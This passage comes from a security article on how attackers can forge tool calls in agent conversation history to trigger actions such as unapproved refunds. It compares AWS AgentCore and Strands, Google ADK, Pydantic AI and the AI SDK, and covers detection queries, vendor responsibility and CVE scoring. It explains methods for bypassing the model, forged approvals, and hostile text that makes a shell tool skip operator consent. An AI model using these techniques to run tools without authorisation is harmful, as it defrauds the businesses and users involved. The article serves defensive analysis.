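When a session is resumed, a genuine tool call can be in a different trace from the model turn that produced it. This can happen if the model requests a refund on Monday and the manager approves it on Wednesday. The query should therefore search the whole conversation, using OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.conversation.id` field where it is available. The shop also has to keep its logs for at least as long as a request can wait for approval.

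Queries that look for tool records in incoming requests can raise false alarms when an agent uses client-side tools. trackr.live warns that a rule matching anything that looks like a tool record would flag every legitimate result from an AgentCore inline function. It's better to check whether the result answers a call that the server has stored as pending.

Missing events are harder to handle. If the logging system loses the record of a model turn, a genuine refund looks exactly like a forged one. A shop that makes 1,000 refunds a day and loses 1 percent of its model-turn records would get about ten false alarms a day.

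Sampling, which keeps only some traces to save money, can also hide attacks. If the shop keeps a random 10 percent of traces, it has no record of about nine out of ten forged refunds. Resumed refunds would cause many false alarms too, because the shop could keep Wednesday's trace after dropping Monday's. Teams using this check should keep every model turn and tool run for their riskiest tools.

On AWS, a separate setting controls how many traces appear in the searchable index, and indexing 1 percent is free. According to trackr.live, this setting doesn't reduce the number of spans kept as logs, so the query should search the logs instead of the index.

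### When the query matches nothing

If the query uses the wrong name for model turns, nearly every tool run triggers an alert, and the team discovers the mistake on the first day. If it uses the wrong name for tool runs, it returns no results, just as it would if there had been no attacks, so the mistake could go unnoticed for months.

The query can also search the wrong place. Classmethod reports that AgentCore agents created since 20 July 2026 send their traces to their own log group by default, while older agents use a shared one unless the developer changes a setting. In CloudTrail, calls to the harness appear under the name `InvokeAgentRuntime`, so a search for `InvokeHarness` finds nothing. AWS's setup instructions require customers to turn on a feature called Transaction Search before sending traces, although AWS also describes harness traces as needing no extra configuration.

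The query should therefore also report how many model turns and tool runs it examined. The shop can compare the number of `issue_refund` runs with the number of agent refunds in its payment system. If the payment system shows 1,000 agent refunds and the query found no `issue_refund` runs, the query is broken.

The team should also test the alert. The nonexistent-tool test can't trigger it on a protected system, because the server rejects the request before any tool runs. Instead, the team can add a fake tool-run event to its test logs, with no matching model turn, and check that somebody receives the alert.

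## Application or framework: who should secure history

When a forged tool call issues a refund, the fault could lie with the framework for running the call or with the shop's application for letting a customer write to the conversation history. Vendors have responded differently to very similar behaviour. Google changed its framework, while AWS fixed its managed service, left the underlying open-source code unchanged, and told developers to keep untrusted history out.

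### Where each product stops checking

Every agent product has a trust boundary, the point after which it acts on data without checking it further. The table lists this boundary for the main products, with the date of the evidence.

| Product | What it trusts | What it checks | What it leaves to the developer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Python SDK | the whole history, and any input other than a string | nothing about who wrote a message | keeping outsiders' messages out, or stripping tool calls from the tail | July 2026 |
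| AgentCore harness | any caller with valid credentials | the structure of the request, including the ban on a tool call in the final message | the rest of the request | November 2026 |
| AgentCore Runtime | any caller with valid credentials | the credentials | everything in the request body | November 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python | stored session events | approvals against the original call, and users' messages for tool calls | who can write to the session store, and who answers an approval request | July 2026 |
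| Pydantic AI, core | the history that the application passes in | the form of the history, which it repairs | cleaning any history that came from a client | undated |
| Pydantic AI, chat adapters | the history that the application loads from storage | the browser's messages, which they clean | login, and turning on server-held history | July 2026 |
| AI SDK | the browser's message list, by default | tool inputs, and signatures on approvals if the developer turns them on | storage and authorisation | August 2026 |
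| LangGraph | its own checkpoints | the types of object it loads | what the value that resumes a run means | November 2025 |
| OpenAI Agents API | the session that OpenAI stores | turn and call identifiers on tool results | running each function safely, and only once | undated |

AG-UI is a protocol, so the framework that receives its messages has to do the checking, as Pydantic AI's adapter does.

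Pydantic's split between core and adapters is a sensible one, because only the adapters receive messages straight from a browser.

AI SDK also takes messages from the browser, but leaves more of the protection optional. According to The Hacker News, Vercel made approvals harder for clients to forge on 10 June 2026, and credited Anthropic's security team and its AI assistant, Claude. AI SDK 7 can sign approvals with an HMAC, but only if the developer turns this on. It can also recheck a tool's inputs before a paused run resumes, which catches malformed arguments but not a well-formed refund request for the wrong amount.

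### How AWS's wording changed

AWS divides security duties between itself and its customers under its shared responsibility model. Broadly, AWS protects the machines and the network, and customers protect what they run on them.

In June 2026, before the fix for CVE-2026-18830, AWS told customers that the harness "does not add a security layer between the caller and the microVM". A microVM is the small virtual machine that AWS starts for each session. The security boundary consisted of checking the caller's credentials and isolating each microVM from the others. Customers were responsible for validating what they sent to `InvokeHarness`.

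By November, AWS had accepted responsibility for the harness's own code, including validating the structure of requests. It had also added a promise about the harness: "Tools run only as a result of model reasoning."

Credentials and isolation still form the boundary, and AWS customers must still validate all `InvokeHarness` input. AWS checks a request's structure but not what its contents mean. If the shop forwarded its customers' messages to a harness, AWS would reject a forged refund call in the final message but accept a false price in an earlier order lookup.

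Some request fields other than messages are also risky. A harness can load skills, which are written instructions and scripts, from cloud storage or a Git repository. AWS treats their content as trusted, and callers can name a different source in each request. If the shop's server forwarded the field that names the source, a customer could give the agent new instructions without forging any history. AWS suggests removing the field from outside requests or allowing only approved sources.

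Customers on AgentCore Runtime have more to do, because Runtime hosts their own agent code and doesn't inspect the messages it passes on. AWS's list of customer duties for Runtime includes agent code and "dependency management". If the shop runs Strands there, it is using a framework AWS wrote on a machine AWS operates, but the shop is still responsible for keeping forged calls away from the framework.

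The shop must also track which customer each session belongs to, since AWS doesn't enforce this. Otherwise, a customer who could submit another person's session identifier through the shop's server might continue that person's conversation.

### The case for making the application responsible

#### Frameworks need to resume interrupted work

Strands Agents deliberately skipped the model for a stored tool call and listed this as a feature in its release notes. trackr.live considers the mechanism legitimate as long as the history contains only messages that the framework produced. On this view, the vulnerability is in the application code that adds a caller's messages without filtering them.

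But a framework can support resuming stored tool calls without running them automatically. It could run a stored call only when the developer calls a separate `resume` function, and otherwise ask the model for a new decision. Strands already has a narrower mechanism like this for interrupts.

A separate function would break some existing applications. A recovery job that relied on the old behaviour might fail or use an extra model turn until somebody changed it to call `resume`. That is a fair reason to introduce the change gradually, perhaps in a major release, but a weaker reason to keep automatic dispatch indefinitely. Developers will notice a stalled job if they forget to call `resume`, but they may not notice a forged refund that gets through because they forgot to filter the history.

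#### A library can't tell where a list came from

The Strands library can't detect whether the application loaded a list of messages from a private database or copied it from a browser. The developer can find out where the list came from, so it seems reasonable to make the developer responsible for checking it.

This is true of a bare list, but a framework can use more information. It was running when the model made each genuine call, so it could have kept a record of pending calls to check against. It can also treat new input differently from stored history. For example, ADK events identify their author, and according to The Hacker News, Google now rejects tool calls in messages written by the user.

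Both solutions have limits. An attacker who can edit stored events may be able to change the author field, and pending-call records must be stored between requests. Strands can run in a short-lived process with no database, so the developer would have to provide storage, or at least a signing key and a shared list of used calls. Many developers of small projects would rather not set that up, and some would turn the protection off.

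Still, a framework can reject a tool call in new input without any storage. It only needs to distinguish new messages from saved history, which it could do by accepting each through a different function.

#### Other services trust authorised callers

AWS compares the harness with three of its older services: Lambda, which runs customers' functions; API Gateway, which forwards requests; and SQS, which stores messages in a queue. They all accept data from authorised callers and leave customers to validate it.

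The comparison fits Runtime well because Runtime, like Lambda, hands the request to code that the customer wrote, and that code determines what the request does. The comparison fits the harness less well because AWS wrote the loop that interprets the messages. A queue only delivers the text "refund 4,000 dollars", whereas the harness used to run the tool.

AWS's advice to customers is also in tension with its bulletin on CVE-2026-18830. AWS tells customers that anyone who passes the credential check can reach every tool on the harness. Taken literally, this would mean that a caller who ran a tool directly gained no new access. But AWS described the flaw in the bulletin as bypassing the model "and associated security controls", so it does count the controls around the model as a security measure, at least in its own service.

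The shop lets customers request refunds from an agent that can issue them, but it doesn't let customers issue refunds themselves. It expects the model to judge whether the lamp is really broken. AWS's stricter rule is still the better assumption when choosing the agent's tools, because a customer could also use prompt injection to get past the model.

### The case for changing the framework

#### One parameter accepts both text and commands

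Strands takes its input through a single parameter. The line `agent(prompt)` sends a question to the model if `prompt` is a string, but can run a tool immediately if it is a list that ends in a tool call. A reviewer who reads only that line can't tell which will happen.

Applications that built database commands by pasting in users' text had a similar problem. Database libraries now let developers pass the command and the user's text separately, so a customer's name can't become part of the command. An agent framework could likewise have one function for asking the model a question and another for continuing a run.

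Defenders of the current design can reply that developers should check the type of any outside input. The check takes one line and makes `agent(prompt)` safe from direct dispatch. That works for developers who know about the problem, but someone who thinks of `prompt` as ordinary text has little reason to suspect that input of the wrong type could trigger a transfer of money, since in most programs it would just cause an error.

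AWS's experience suggests the mistake is easy to make. According to Techzine's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents*, the harness runs on Strands. AWS maintained both, yet the harness passed callers' tool calls to the Strands loop. Its engineers may have had no written warning, since the researchers told The Hacker News that AWS changed the documentation in response to their report. Developers outside AWS who built on Strands before that change would have been in the same position.

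#### Every filter has to match the dispatcher

A filter in the application works only if it removes exactly what the framework would run. Developers using Strands Agents therefore need to know an internal detail to understand why the filter needs a loop: the dispatcher inspects only the last message. If a later version inspected more of the history, a filter written for the current rule could miss a call without producing an error.

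Even framework developers find it hard to keep a history filter consistent with the code that runs pending calls. Pydantic maintained both, and its filter still missed a forged call when cleaning removed a later message.

But Pydantic's design had one clear advantage. Its filter is part of the library, so teams could get the repaired version by upgrading. Strands Agents publishes its filter as sample code for developers to copy. If someone finds a mistake in it, AWS can correct the documentation, but every team that copied the code will have to find and fix its own version. Moving the filter into the SDK would be a small improvement, and AWS could keep direct dispatch.

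The best reply to the argument is that developers who accept only strings don't need the filter. For applications that need structured messages, AWS recommends inspecting incoming messages in a Strands hook on `BeforeInvocationEvent`, which runs before either the model or a tool, so direct dispatch doesn't skip it. The developer still has to write the check, and like any other filter, it has to follow the dispatcher's rule.

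### Which behaviours received a CVE

A CVE identifier marks a publicly disclosed vulnerability, and security teams use it to look up affected products and fixes. The vendor's decision on whether to issue a CVE for the behaviours below seems to have depended partly on whether an existing safeguard failed.

| Behaviour | What the vendor changed | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's harness runs a caller's tool call | AWS's servers now reject it | yes |
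| The Strands Python SDK runs a tool call at the tail | the documentation | no |
| Strands' shell tool runs a command without asking the operator | the tools package | yes |
| ADK accepts a forged approval | the framework | yes |
| ADK runs a tool call from a user's message in resumable mode | the framework | no |
| Pydantic AI's filter misses a forged tool call | the filter | yes |

The shell tool in the Strands Agents Tools package is a useful comparison because it is also open-source code from AWS. It normally requests the operator's consent before running a command. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733*, hostile text could lead the model to set the `non_interactive` option, which skipped this request. AWS issued the CVE, listed the affected versions and fixed the problem in version 0.8.0.

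The tail check probably has no CVE because it worked as AWS intended, whereas the shell tool had a safeguard that failed. A general policy against issuing CVEs for open-source code is not the reason.

Pydantic treated the filter's failure as a vulnerability and released fixes for both major versions of its library. It could have made a similar argument, that applications shouldn't rely on an extra layer of protection. The CVE record that OSV reproduces describes the filter as a "defense-in-depth default", meaning an extra layer that is on unless the developer turns it off.

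Comparing products by counting CVEs can therefore be misleading. Pydantic AI has a CVE because its filter for browser messages had a gap. The Strands Python SDK has no such filter, so it can't have a CVE for a gap in one. An up-to-date Pydantic AI is safer than Strands for handling a browser's history, but a buyer counting CVEs could easily conclude the opposite.

Google's decisions don't fit the pattern perfectly. The Hacker News describes a second way to attack ADK, in which resumable mode ran tool calls from a user's messages. The release notes for version 2.5.0 list the fix for this separately from the fix for forged approvals. The researchers said that they found both problems, and that Google issued a CVE only for forged approvals because those affected the default configuration. Resumable mode is newer and off by default.

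Google described its fix as preventing callers from bypassing the model and running any registered tool. It therefore treated as a bug what AWS documents as a feature in Strands. Google's fix was probably easier than one in Strands would be, because users don't normally write tool calls, so ADK can reject one from a user without blocking genuine calls. In Strands, a forged call and a genuine call left by a crash can have the same assistant label, so AWS would have to add something to the framework to tell them apart.

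### What a dependency scanner misses

As Wysopal points out, a dependency scanner can't flag the Strands problem, because there is no advisory to match and no fixed version to install.

Supporters of a framework fix see this as a reason to publish a CVE for Strands. Many teams will never read the page on trusted message history, but they will investigate a CVE warning in their build system.

A CVE on its own could make things worse, though. It would trigger a warning for every application that contains the Strands Python SDK, including those that pass it only strings and keep their history private. Without a fixed version to install, teams would have to check each application by hand, and many would probably dismiss the warning. A CVE would be much more useful if AWS first changed the default behaviour, because scanners could then flag older versions and recommend an upgrade.

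Scanners also depend on accurate records. The Hacker News found that the structured data for Vercel's OpenCode flaw gave a fixed version that contradicted the record's text. A scanner that reads only the structured data could recommend the wrong version or mark a vulnerable one as safe. The Hacker News had to use Vercel's advisories on GitHub to work out which versions were safe.

For now, a team that uses Strands has to inspect its own code. It can search for every place that starts an agent and trace the input back to its source. Lists from a request, a queue or a shared database need the most attention. Wysopal likewise says that the fix is in an application's architecture and data flow.

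How the team describes the finding may affect whether anybody fixes it. trackr.live warns that reporting it as an unpatched flaw in Strands will start an argument, because AWS documents the behaviour. It recommends reporting that the application's own entry point passes untrusted structured input to a loop that will act on it. The team can confirm this with a test and fix it without waiting for AWS.

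### Why similar flaws got different scores

AWS's flaw scored 8.1 and Pydantic's scored 6.5 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The scores rest on different assumptions about who could attack and how much damage they could do.

The score for AWS's flaw is based on an attacker with low privileges, meaning at least an ordinary account. AWS could be confident about this because it runs the service and checks every caller's credentials. The score for Pydantic's flaw is based on an attacker with no privileges. Pydantic supplies a library and can't know whether an application requires a login before users reach the adapter, so it makes sense to assume that it doesn't. Google made the same assumption about ADK.

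Pydantic's score is still lower because it assumes low damage to confidentiality and integrity, while AWS's assumes high damage to both. All the other inputs are identical, so the standard formula gives a simple comparison:

| Assumed damage | No privileges needed | Low privileges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5 (Pydantic AI's published score) | 5.4 |
| High | 9.1 | 8.1 (AgentCore's published score) |

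Changing the assumed damage moves the score by 2.6 or 2.7 points, while changing the required privileges moves it by about one point. The same Pydantic AI flaw would have scored 9.1 and counted as critical if it had received AWS's damage ratings.

The harm depends on an agent's tools, but a vendor has to choose a single rating to cover all applications, so neither damage rating is wrong in general.

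Another difference between the version 4.0 scores is that Google's 9.3 for ADK includes serious damage to other systems connected to the vulnerable one, while AWS's 8.6 includes none. Leaving out that damage seems too optimistic for many agents, because their tools often exist to change something in another system. When the shop's agent issues a refund, for example, the loss appears in the payment system.

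The published scores are therefore a poor guide to which flaw a company should fix first. The shop can set better priorities by recalculating each score for its own system. If anyone on the internet can open a chat and the agent can refund any order, the shop should score the flaw as requiring no privileges and causing high damage to integrity, whichever vendor's framework it uses.
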